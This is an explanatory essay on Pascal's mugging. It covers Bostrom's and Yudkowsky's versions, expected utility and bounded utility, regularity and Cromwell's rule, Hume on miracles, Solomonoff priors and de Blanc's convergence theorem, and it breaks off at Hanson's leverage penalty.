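# Pascal's mugging and the question of when a tiny probability justifies ignoring a claim

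## What is Pascal's mugging, and what does it mean to ignore a claim?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. A stranger asks for money and, without offering evidence, makes a wildly improbable claim that involves an enormous reward or threat. If you weigh the stakes against the chance that the stranger is honest, paying appears to be the rational choice. Few people want to pay, and philosophers disagree about why not. Their disagreement matters well beyond this case because people dismiss many claims every day that they could not prove false.

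### Two muggers

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) tells the story as a dialogue in a dark alley. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers a deal to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring him ten times its contents the next day. Pascal declines. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger raises the return to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably answers that his wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks a man in an alley is far less likely to turn up with 20,000 livres than with 100.

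The mugger then offers happy life instead of money. He claims magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension" that let him grant any finite amount of it, and he asks Pascal how likely this is before naming an amount. Pascal gives one chance in a quadrillion (10^15) that the powers exist, and one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger both has them and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal exactly fair, since a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of that many days is worth one day on average. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which is worth 100 days on average and leaves Pascal a surplus of 99, or "nearly 100" in the mugger's words. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet.

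The order of the mugger's questions matters. Pascal lowered his probability as the mugger promised more money, but he committed himself to a single probability for any promised number of happy days. As Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a mugger can then always raise the payoff until the offer is worth taking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which the stranger makes a threat instead of a promise. The stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. "Outside the Matrix" here means from a world that runs ours as a computer simulation. In Donald Knuth's notation, which the threat uses, one arrow is ordinary exponentiation (3^3 = 27) and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3^^3 is 3^(3^3),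 or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The number in the threat has one more arrow than that.

Yudkowsky chose 3^^^^3 as the number of victims because it is gigantic yet short to describe. Suppose a person gives hypotheses lower probabilities the longer their shortest full descriptions are. The probability of the threat then falls far more slowly than the number of victims rises. Even if 3^^^^3 is multiplied by a decimal fraction with enough zeros to fill the Bible before its first 1, the result is still roughly 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky worried in particular about an artificial intelligence that calculated strictly this way. A human would laugh the mugger off, but the program would have only the calculation to go by, and the threat might outweigh all its other goals. He himself would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality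 than hand over the five dollars. He had discussed a variant with friends in 2006, admitted that he still had no satisfactory resolution, and put the question to his readers.

Yudkowsky later complained that the version in the philosophy journal uses too small a number, a thousand quadrillion, or 10^18. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he would readily put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10^18, which makes the offer a bad one. He thinks the mugger needs something like 10^(10^100) to cause real trouble. His complaint is fair about the arithmetic but less fair to the dialogue, because Bostrom's Pascal has already agreed to a single probability for all promises, and the mugger could have named the larger figure just as easily.

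In the same follow-up post, Yudkowsky says he regrets coining the term, because people had begun to use it for any high-stakes appeal that left them feeling mugged, whether or not the probability was low. Others have argued for a narrower use. In *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, XiXiDu (2014) asked the LessWrong forum which cases deserve the name. The commenter jimrandomh answered that none of the proposed cases did, because the size of the impact and the smallness of the probability are entangled in the original but not in a merely unlikely disaster. *Most\* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks without finding it paradoxical. A one-in-a-million chance is ten billion times more probable than what Pascal grants the mugger.

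### How the mugging differs from Pascal's wager

The name alludes to Pascal's argument for belief in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the argument's usual modern form, in which a person who wagers for God gains an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome is finite. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is infinite, so the expected reward is infinite however unlikely the person thinks God's existence is, as long as the probability is above zero. Subtracting the finite burdens of a pious life doesn't change that.

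Critics also object to the wager's use of infinity. Someone who rejects the wager and goes for a hamburger still has some small chance of ending up a believer, and that chance times infinity is infinite, so by the wager's own arithmetic getting the hamburger has the same expected value as piety. Critics can also describe, for any deity who rewards belief, another who rewards disbelief. When every option has infinite expected value, the calculation gives no reason to prefer one.

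The mugger tells Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite", which rules out most of these escapes. With finite stakes, halving the probability halves the expected value, as it should. Rival possibilities cancel only if they match exactly, and Yudkowsky points out that even a minute difference in their probabilities, multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives, far outweighs five dollars. Finite stakes also have a drawback for the mugger, because an infinite reward would work at any positive probability, while a finite one works only above a certain probability. A more sceptical victim must therefore be promised more. This difference may be smaller than it looks. Hájek and Jackson observe in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that the wager has a finite audience, so some member of it assigns the lowest positive probability to God's existence, and a large enough finite heaven would sway even that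 person.

### Probability, expected value and utility

The probabilities in these stories are subjective. They measure how confident a person is in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and philosophers also call them credences. They can't be calculated from past frequencies, because nobody has a record of earlier visitors from the Seventh Dimension. Evidence changes them. Suppose a shopkeeper believes that one banknote in 100 is forged, and she tests a note with a pen that marks 90% of forgeries but also 9% of genuine notes. Her prior, the probability before this evidence, is 1 in 100. The pen marks the note. The likelihood ratio is ten, because a mark is ten times as probable if the note is forged as it is if the note is genuine. Out of 1,000 notes, the pen would mark 9 of the 10 forgeries and about 89 of the 990 genuine notes, so her posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 9 in 98,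 or roughly 9%. This is much higher than her prior, but she should still think the note is probably genuine.

The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson use a coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails, so the expected value in dollars is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Refusing the bet is worth 0, so one should take it. The $4.50 is roughly the average payoff per toss over many tosses, and one traditional defence of maximising expected value is that people who do so come out ahead in the long run.

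Kosonen points out that this defence works only for some sequences of gambles, and it fails for the mugging. If muggers stopped Pascal every night for eighty years, he would hear about 29,000 offers. At one in 10 quadrillion each, the chance that any of them paid out would be about three in a trillion, so he would almost certainly lose 29,000 wallets and gain nothing. This does not refute the rule, because other arguments for it start from conditions on consistent preference and don't rely on the long run. But a person who maximises expected value only because it works out best on average has no reason to deal with the mugger.

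Expected utility is the same sum with utilities in place of amounts, where utility measures how much a person values an outcome. Utility need not be proportional to money. For example, $100 might have a utility of 10 for someone and $400 a utility of only 20. A 40% chance of $400 then has a higher expected value than a certain $100 ($160 against $100) but a lower expected utility (8 against 10), so that person can reasonably take the $100.

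For Bostrom's Pascal, utility does not taper off in this way. He counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and doubling the days doubles their value at any scale. His utility function is therefore unbounded, meaning that each outcome has a finite utility but there is no upper limit on how large that utility can be. A bounded utility function has an upper and a lower limit. If Pascal's upper limit were the worth of a million happy days, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance could never be worth more than a ten-billionth of a day to him, so he would keep his wallet. A limit above 10 quadrillion days would still leave him exposed to the same mugger at the same credence.

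As Kosonen notes, the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply a bounded utility function, so Pascal's unbounded one is unorthodox. His view is still easy to sympathise with when the units are lives, since it seems odd that another happy life should matter less because many others already exist. An expected-utility maximiser who fully accepts his view is committed to what philosophers call fanaticism, the thesis that any chance of a prize, however tiny, outweighs any certain finite good if the prize is large enough.

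### Four ways to ignore a claim

The natural reaction to both stories is that one should ignore the mugger. Ignoring the mugger could mean several things that are easy to confuse.

A person might give the claim a probability of zero. This works as a defence because zero times any finite payoff is zero. By the usual convention, zero times infinity is also zero, which is why Pascal's wager does not persuade a strict atheist, who gives God's existence a probability of zero. But no likelihood ratio can raise a probability of zero, so the person could never come to believe the mugger, even if he tore open the sky, as he does in *Pascal's Muggle*. Zero does seem right for some possible events, such as Hájek and Jackson's example of a radium atom decaying at *exactly* noon. That chance is zero because probability is spread over a continuum of instants, and the mugger's claim involves nothing comparable.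 Kosonen raises a further objection against people who assign zero to the St. Petersburg game, a coin game with an infinite expected payoff, in order to escape its paradoxes. She argues that probabilities should depend on evidence, which a wish to avoid an awkward decision does not provide.

Small-probability discounting, by contrast, means agreeing with Pascal that the mugger has one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise, but leaving that chance out of the decision. The eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this for the St. Petersburg game, writing in a letter that Kosonen quotes that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". The discounter still bases the probability on the evidence, so new evidence can raise it enough to count again.

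Someone who declines to investigate a claim may have no view about it except that looking into it is probably not worth the time and effort. Oddly, Bostrom's Pascal ignores the mugger in this way. He takes the story seriously enough to give up his wallet, but he never asks for a small demonstration, even though the mugger has just said that he can produce any finite sum of money.

Finally, one can refuse to act on this speaker's word. The listener can reject the step from "he says so" to "I should hand over my wallet" while still counting every probability, however small. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) offers a way to do so within classical decision theory, modelled on the objection about rival gods. The mugger offers one improbable reward for paying, but keeping the wallet might bring many other equally improbable rewards. If these are symmetric with the first,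 the mugger's offer loses its advantage. The symmetry is the weak point, because a listener may think that explicit promises come true slightly more often than rewards nobody has mentioned, and the mugger can exploit even a small difference by promising a large enough reward. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the dialogue in another direction. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for his own mistakes about expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him plan against the next mugger.

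Someone can refuse to act on a claim while still giving it a nonzero probability, counting that probability in her decisions, and investigating it. For example, a man rings Ana's doorbell and tells her that her boiler is leaking deadly carbon monoxide, which he will fix for $300 in cash. She puts the probability of such a leak at 1 in 10,000, and his claim doesn't change her estimate because he plainly says the same at every door. If surviving a leak is worth $5 million to her, full protection against one is worth $500. But she thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that this man would fix anything, so his $300 offer is worth $5 to her. She turns him down and buys a reliable carbon monoxide alarm for $30, which is worth close to $500 by the same calculation. The alarm also lets her check whether there is a leak.

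Other combinations are just as coherent. If Ana dropped every probability below 1 in 1,000 from her decisions, she would not buy the alarm, but she could still glance at one that her landlord had already installed, and take the leak seriously if the alarm sounded. If workmen were coming in the morning to replace the boiler, she might spend the night at her sister's and never find out whether it leaked. She would then have acted on the possibility of a leak without investigating it. Only a probability of zero rules out some of these combinations. A leak with zero probability adds nothing to any expected-value sum, so Ana would have to leave it out of her decisions, and if the alarm went off she would have to conclude that it was faulty.

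## Does a very small prior settle the matter?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why Ana's alarm could never persuade her of a leak if she began at zero. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior. Evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is one in a quadrillion, but if the prior is zero, the posterior is zero whatever the evidence.

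*Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (Cook, 2008) compares a musician who claims to identify composers with a drunk who claims to predict coin tosses. Each is right ten times out of ten. Most people would trust the musician more at the outset, and they should still do so afterwards, but the successes make both claims more credible. However, someone who initially gave the drunk's claim a probability of zero would find it no more credible after ten successes, or even ten thousand. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice against such priors "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

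Regularity is a closely related principle. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives, a person who assigns a credence to a logically consistent proposition should assign one above zero. David Lewis defended regularity by arguing that anyone who violates it will stubbornly refuse to believe some things regardless of the evidence. Another defence appeals to betting. If Ana's credence in a leak is zero, she should regard it as fair to give away a ticket that pays its holder $1 if there is a leak, even though she might lose a dollar and has nothing to gain.

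### Objections to regularity

Some events seem to have a probability of zero even though they could happen. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, describes a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Its centre might land exactly on the vertical line that halves the board. That line lies inside a strip one-tenth as wide as the board, so the chance is below 1 in 10. It also lies inside ever narrower strips, so the chance is below every positive real number. Lewis and Brian Skyrms assigned such events infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any positive real number.

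Easwaran replies that infinitesimals don't cure stubbornness. Only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal prior could raise an infinitesimal prior to an ordinary posterior, and evidence with a probability of zero can similarly raise a prior of zero. The formula above doesn't cover that second case, because it divides by P(E), but several broader theories of conditional probability do, and they allow a posterior above zero. If one could learn of an exact landing on the line, learning of it could raise its probability from zero. If nobody could ever learn of it, refusing to believe it is hardly stubborn. Easwaran would distinguish the possible from the impossible by something other than unconditional probability, such as conditional credences. But Thong (2025) shows in *Not staying regular?* that several claims along these lines contradict a plausible view about lotteries over all the natural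 numbers.

Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, sets infinity aside and objects that no human being could obey the rule, because there are far too many coherent hypotheses for a limited mind to give each a probability and keep them all up to date. A poker player deciding whether to call a bet considers the 52 standard cards. She leaves out the possibility that her opponent holds an earl of quills, which amounts to giving it probability zero within her model of the game. She could reserve 1% for "something else", but she would have no idea what her bet would pay then. For Greco, being open-minded means being willing to replace the model. If an earl of quills turns up on the table, the player should rethink the game.

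Greco's objection applies more directly to the mugger than the dart example does. Pascal had presumably never considered Operators from the Seventh Dimension before that night, so he had no prior for them at all. His mind's limited capacity excuses him for not having thought of them. But once he has heard the claim, he can't say the hypothesis is too much for his mind to hold, so limited capacity is no reason to give it zero probability.

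Greco also mentions an objection from Alan Hájek. Some coherent hypotheses involve gambles with infinite expected utility. Giving them all a nonzero probability would make the expected utility of every option either undefined or infinite, as with the hamburger in Pascal's wager. This is a serious problem for decision theory, but it is not evidence that the hypotheses are false. Kosonen made the same point about the St. Petersburg game.

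Regularity, though, requires only a probability above zero, however small. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguments that move from a nonzero probability to a much larger one. One example is a philosopher's defence of the hypothesis that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which used the claim that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. The post objects to assigning a probability that high to an implausible claim without substantial new evidence. One per cent is ten trillion times the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gives to the mugger's powers, and Cromwell's rule does not justify moving from the smaller number to the larger.

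### How much evidence a small prior requires

Bayes' theorem is easier to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the shopkeeper's banknote, prior odds of 1 to 99 and a likelihood ratio of 10 give posterior odds of 10 to 99. Pascal's probability of one in a quadrillion is equivalent to prior odds of about 1 to 10^15. Evidence for the mugger's claim would therefore need a combined likelihood ratio of about 10^15 to bring it to even odds.

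People often count evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Fifty doublings multiply the odds by about 1.1 × 10^15, so Pascal is about 50 bits short of even odds. A piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten, such as a mark from a shopkeeper's pen, supplies about 3.3 bits. Fifteen independent pieces of that strength bring him to even odds, and three more bring him to 1,000 to 1. That seems a modest requirement for belief in magic. A probability of zero is infinitely far down the same scale, and Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that only infinitely strong evidence could raise it.

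This depends mostly on the pieces of evidence being independent. Suppose the mugger performs fifteen astonishing card tricks. An ordinary man would rarely manage the first, but a man who did is probably a conjurer, and a conjurer can manage the other fourteen. The later tricks therefore add very little evidence. Rival explanations can also limit what any amount of evidence achieves. Suppose Pascal gives a one-in-a-billion chance to a hoax that could reproduce every demonstration the mugger might offer. The hoax starts out a million times more probable than the powers, and it stays that way because each demonstration is equally likely under both. The probability Pascal gives to the powers could not rise above about one in a million unless he saw something the hoaxers could not stage.

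### Two reports of a lottery win

A single newspaper report can also be enough to overcome a very small prior. Suppose a lottery has 14 million equally likely numbers, and a newspaper that misreports the result once in 1,000 draws prints one of them as the winner. Now suppose a stranger who bought one ticket says "I won". Every winner would say so, but so would 1 in 1,000 losers.

| | The newspaper prints this number | The stranger says "I won" |
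|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 14 million |
| Chance of this report if it is true | 999 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of this report if it is false | about 1 in 14 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 14 billion | 1,000 |
| Posterior | 99.9% | about 1 in 14,000 |

Both sources are wrong, or lie, once in 1,000 opportunities, and both report something with the same tiny prior. The results differ because a newspaper that errs could print any of nearly 14 million wrong numbers, so it is very unlikely to print this one by mistake, while every loser who lies makes the same claim. If 14 million people held one ticket each, with a different number on every ticket, there would be one winner and about 14,000 losers saying "I won".

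The newspaper would lose its advantage if its errors were concentrated on one result. If the page template contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 as a placeholder, and every error consists of forgetting to replace it, the newspaper's overall accuracy is the same as before. But when it prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, that report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1,000, and the chance that those numbers really won is again about 1 in 14,000. Readers can still trust its reports of every other result.

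### Hume on miracles

David Hume made the most famous case for rejecting testimony because of what it reports. In "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he starts from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He argues that we trust certain kinds of witness because experience has taught us that they are usually right. But a miracle violates a law of nature, which is also supported by extensive and uniform experience, so we have to weigh one body of experience against the other. Hume concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event it reports. When someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the witness is deceiving him or has been deceived, or that the event happened, and he rejects "the greater miracle".

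Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, tests this maxim on events that are merely improbable. It works well for a yes-or-no test of a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. If the test errs far more often than that, most positive results are false, as most of the shopkeeper's pen marks were. People are notoriously bad at this kind of problem because they look at the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the condition is. Millican credits Hume with implicitly identifying this mistake.

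Hume's maxim fails when applied to the newspaper's lottery reports. The newspaper misreports one draw in 1,000, but any particular number is far less likely than that to win, so the maxim seems to imply that readers should never believe the results. Reppert makes this objection with an example in which the *Arizona Republic* reports that he has won. Millican attributes the problem to the assumption that each kind of testimony has a fixed strength, whatever it reports. His example is a prize draw with four outcomes, some far more likely than others, and a newspaper whose errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. Its reports of the most likely outcome are almost always true and its reports of the rarest are almost always false, so no single figure describes how far to trust the paper.

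Richard Price, the minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes died, was among the first to answer Hume in these terms. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes Price's *Four Dissertations* of 1767 as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume's argument on miracles. In a passage that Millican quotes, Price argues that improbability doesn't reduce the capacity of testimony to report truth. If witnesses have no motive to deceive and are wrong one time in ten, then whatever they report has a nine in ten chance of being true. This reasoning works for the lottery newspaper, which is right 99.9% of the time and whose report is 99.9% likely to be true, but it fails for the genetic test, which produces mostly false alarms even though no one is trying to deceive. Price assumed, as Hume had, that testimony has a fixed strength, and he needed to attack that assumption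 to answer Hume.

A better Bayesian reply keeps Hume's comparison but replaces the probability that the witness would say something false with the probability that he would give *this* report falsely, which can be far lower. The event becomes more likely than not, roughly, when its prior exceeds that figure. A prior of one in 14 million is greater than the newspaper's one in 14 billion, so we should believe the newspaper, but it is less than the stranger's one in 1,000, so we should doubt the stranger. With independent witnesses, we multiply their probabilities, which lowers the figure further. Hume thought that an Indian prince reasoned justly when he refused to believe the first reports that water freezes. The prince may well have been right to doubt the first traveller, but he should have believed the story after hearing it from enough travellers who came from different places and had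 no common reason to invent it. Reports of miracles often lack this independence, since believers may share both a motive and a source.

The philosopher John Earman is much harsher. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, quotes him calling Hume's argument "a shambles from which little emerges intact", and reports his charge that the supposed proof from uniform experience is little more than dogma. If uniform experience made the laws of nature certain, a miracle would have a prior of zero and testimony would be useless. Some of Hume's phrases suggest that the laws are certain in this way. But he also allows that proofs differ in strength and can conflict, and his maxim would have no purpose if testimony could never outweigh the evidence against a miracle.

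### Extraordinary claims and ordinary evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a version of Hume's thought, the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The maxim is sound if "extraordinary evidence" means evidence with a very large likelihood ratio, but such evidence need not be rare or dramatic. Mark Xu, in *Strong evidence is common* (2021), gives his own name as an example. Before he introduces himself, the odds that a person is called Mark Xu are perhaps 1 to a million. Afterwards, most people would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". Those two words have shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits, which is nearly half of what Pascal needs.

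Commenters on the post suspected a trick. Ronny Fernandez suggested that extraordinary claims have priors much lower than one in a million. Marcello Herreshoff argued that large likelihood ratios are common when they raise an unlikely hypothesis to the point where it deserves consideration, but much less common when they have to raise it from there to near certainty. If one person in 1,000 were an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, inspecting a licence couldn't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of Xu's name. Both points are fair, and neither undermines the example, but they do suggest that the first bits of evidence are easier to get than later ones.

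*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, gives a contrasting example. Someone asks the author whether he is evil, and he says "no". The answer is worth about one bit at most, because evil people would say the same. Giving one's name takes just as little effort but is much stronger evidence, because people who give false names have many to choose from and seldom a reason to pick "Mark Xu". A name that many people had reason to give falsely would be weaker evidence, and one commenter on Xu's post says he would be suspicious of a man who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore.

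As evidence, the mugger's speech is closer to the denial than to the name, because any thief who has forgotten his gun has a reason to try it and loses nothing by doing so. If every real Operator would make the speech and 1 in 1,000 ordinary thieves would too, its likelihood ratio is 1,000, or about ten bits. Bostrom's Pascal states his credence of one in a quadrillion after the mugger has announced his powers, so on these figures he must have started at about one in 10^18, and the announcement can't raise his credence any further. The speech also doesn't single out the mugger's own story. A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes that it should also draw attention to other unlikely hypotheses, such as that he is an evil tempter.

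Pascal is therefore entitled to ask for another 50 bits of evidence before he considers it as likely as not that the mugger has the powers. He should be able to say what would count as that evidence, though he couldn't with some of the far smaller priors that people have proposed for such claims. He may also decide that looking for the evidence isn't worth the trouble. But the mugger can agree with all of this and still ask for the wallet, because his offer never depended on Pascal thinking the powers likely.

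## Does a larger promise make a claim less likely?

Bostrom's Pascal values an offer of n happy days at n × p(n) days, where p(n) is the probability that the mugger delivers n days if he promises them. Pascal values his wallet at one day. If p(n) falls at least as fast as n grows, raising a bad offer never makes it a good one, and the mugging fails. If p(n) falls more slowly and keeps doing so, the mugger can succeed by continuing to raise the offer.

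Suppose p(n) is 1/(1,000n). Every promise is then worth a thousandth of a day, whether the mugger promises ten days or 10^18. Now suppose p(n) falls only with the square root of the promise, as 1/(10^16 × √n). A promise of 10^18 days is then worth a ten-millionth of a day, but a promise of 10^32 days is worth one day. Pascal should accept any larger promise, even though he gives the mugger less than one chance in 10^32 of delivering.

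The probability someone gives the initial promise also matters. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers someone who gives a promise of 10 quadrillion one chance in a quadrillion, and a promise of 1,000 quadrillion one chance in 100 quadrillion. His probability falls as fast as the promise grows, but each deal still has an expected value of ten, so he would pay for either. Correcting his estimates for likely error, as Russell's Arnauld advises, would reduce the deals' expected value only by some finite factor, and a larger promise can make up for that.

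### Who names a number first

Pascal thought the mugger far less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. In *Counting on numbers*, a reply printed directly after Bostrom's dialogue, Baumann (2009) asks why Pascal didn't reason the same way about happy days, and notes that the mugger never objected to this reasoning about money. Baumann describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In a second game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1, which is the same as m being greater than n. Pascal went first in this second game when he told the mugger "one in 10 quadrillion" before hearing the promise. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* makes a similar point in logical terms: the mugger first fixes a probability and then picks a payoff to beat it, when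 the probability should be a function of the payoff.

This gives Pascal a good reason to wait until he has heard the promise, but it doesn't show how far he should lower his probability afterwards. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* criticizes Baumann for calling a probability independent of the promise "extremely implausible" without further justification. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* gives a reason why the probability might not change. The mugger would use the same magic to deliver any number of days, so what matters is whether he has it.

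A commenter on that post argued that the probability does depend on the promise, since Pascal might give the mugger an 80% chance of managing an easy card trick. The post's author answered that ordinary people can do card tricks, and that the chance of the mugger doing one *by magic* is as low as ever. I think both are right, because p(n) combines the chance that the mugger keeps his promise by ordinary means with the chance that he keeps it by magic.

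The chance that the mugger delivers by ordinary means shrinks quickly as the promise grows, and is almost zero for anything longer than a human life. But if Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has unlimited powers and keeps his word at one in 10^20, p(n) stays near one in 10^20 however large n becomes, unless liars are more likely than real Operators to name enormous numbers.

Pascal could avoid this floor by giving unlimited powers a probability of zero, as another commenter on the post recommended, while allowing that the mugger might have powers up to any particular limit. That would break Cromwell's rule, and he would still need to say how quickly the probability falls as the limit rises.

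In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Pascal assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He puts the probability of receiving x promised days at 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), which keeps the expected value of every offer below a millionth of a day. The mugger then produces his Boss, who says that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues silently promise Pascal x days each. When Pascal adds up the expected value of all the promises he might hear, the sum now grows without limit. He can fix this by replacing x with 2^x in the denominator, but the mugger calls that ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for the change is that it lets him keep his wallet. He didn't need a new formula, because the first would have been enough if he had applied it to the total on offer, x × 2^x days, instead of to each colleague's share. But the mugger could fairly call the first formula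 ad hoc too, so Pascal still needs a reason for the probability to fall that doesn't come from his wish to keep his wallet.

### Short programs and enormous numbers

Solomonoff induction, a general theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, assigns priors by a fixed rule. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a sequence of observations. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. As observations come in, the method removes every program that contradicts them and rescales the remaining weights. It then predicts what comes next by averaging the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

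Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, describes Solomonoff's theory as combining Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits. Solomonoff's central theorem is that the theory's predictions rapidly approach the correct ones if a computable process generates the observations. No computer can calculate exactly the weights it gives to explanations, so the theory is an ideal for reasoners to approximate.

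A program's weight depends on its length, not on its running time or memory use. Suppose a program describes the mugger's world and contains the expression 3^^^3 for the number of people at stake. Adding another arrow lengthens the program by one character, which divides its weight by 256 at eight bits per character. The number of people, however, rises from a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes to a number too large to write conveniently as such a tower.

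The rule does protect Pascal when the numbers are smaller. *Pascal's Muggle* considers a mugger who offers to save 10^100 lives. A full description of his world must include its laws of physics and the mind of a being who makes such offers. If this takes more than 332 bits, the weight is below one in 10^100 and the offer is worth less than one life. But for 10^(10^100) lives, the same answer would require a description of more than 10^100 bits, and the story is not plausibly that complicated. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* says that this kind of prior gives any statement involving a number N a probability of at most 1/N. This is roughly true for typical numbers, whose shortest descriptions are about as long as their digits, but false for numbers like 3^^^^3, which are the ones a mugger would choose.

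In his original post, Yudkowsky asks whether to penalise programs for using a lot of time or memory. Such a penalty would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes far less computing than real galaxies.

### An expected value that does not exist

The trouble doesn't even require a mugger, as de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved. He considers an agent facing an unknown environment, which turns each whole number the agent enters into another whole number. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem has two main assumptions:

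- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, and some computable formula supplies a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities.
- The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of the new input is therefore undefined, because the sum of utilities multiplied by probabilities does not converge. Every unbounded computable utility function satisfies the second assumption, while the sum always converges for a bounded function. So with a prior of this kind, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

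The proof relies on a function that grows too fast for any computer to calculate. Number all possible programs, and let B(x) be the largest output that any of the programs up to number x gives for the new input, ignoring those that never finish. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it didn't, some computable function F would be larger than B everywhere. One could then write a program that finds its own number, p, and outputs F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as the output of program p, which contradicts F being larger than B everywhere.

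De Blanc next converts each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with all the results so far, and for the new input it predicts a result whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. Because a computer could carry out this conversion, the lower bounds on the hypotheses' probabilities shrink at a computable rate. B exceeds every computable function at infinitely many points, so infinitely many hypotheses have utilities so large that, even after multiplication by their probabilities, each changes the expected utility sum by at least 1, and the sum cannot converge.

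Keeping the wallet therefore has no defined expected utility either, so Pascal can't use expected utility to decide whether to pay. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If utility has a lower bound but no upper bound, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or infinite. He admits that it is questionable to assume utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, as if a person cared about seeing his family but not about the family itself. He suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function. Other options are to consider fewer hypotheses or to use an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions were the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility would be unbounded but every expected utility would be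 finite.

LessWrong's page on the mugging warns against reading the theorem as proof that unbounded utility is inconsistent in itself. The result also depends heavily on the prior. To keep both an unbounded, computable utility function and finite sums, one must either give some computable hypotheses a probability of zero or let probabilities fall faster than any computable lower bound allows. The second option requires a prior that accounts for the stakes.

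### One person among N

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a prior in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, he proposed assuming that a random person's claims about what they can do are mostly unrelated to whether many people actually come to harm. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty. It lowers a claim's prior in proportion to the number of people you alone could affect if the claim were true.

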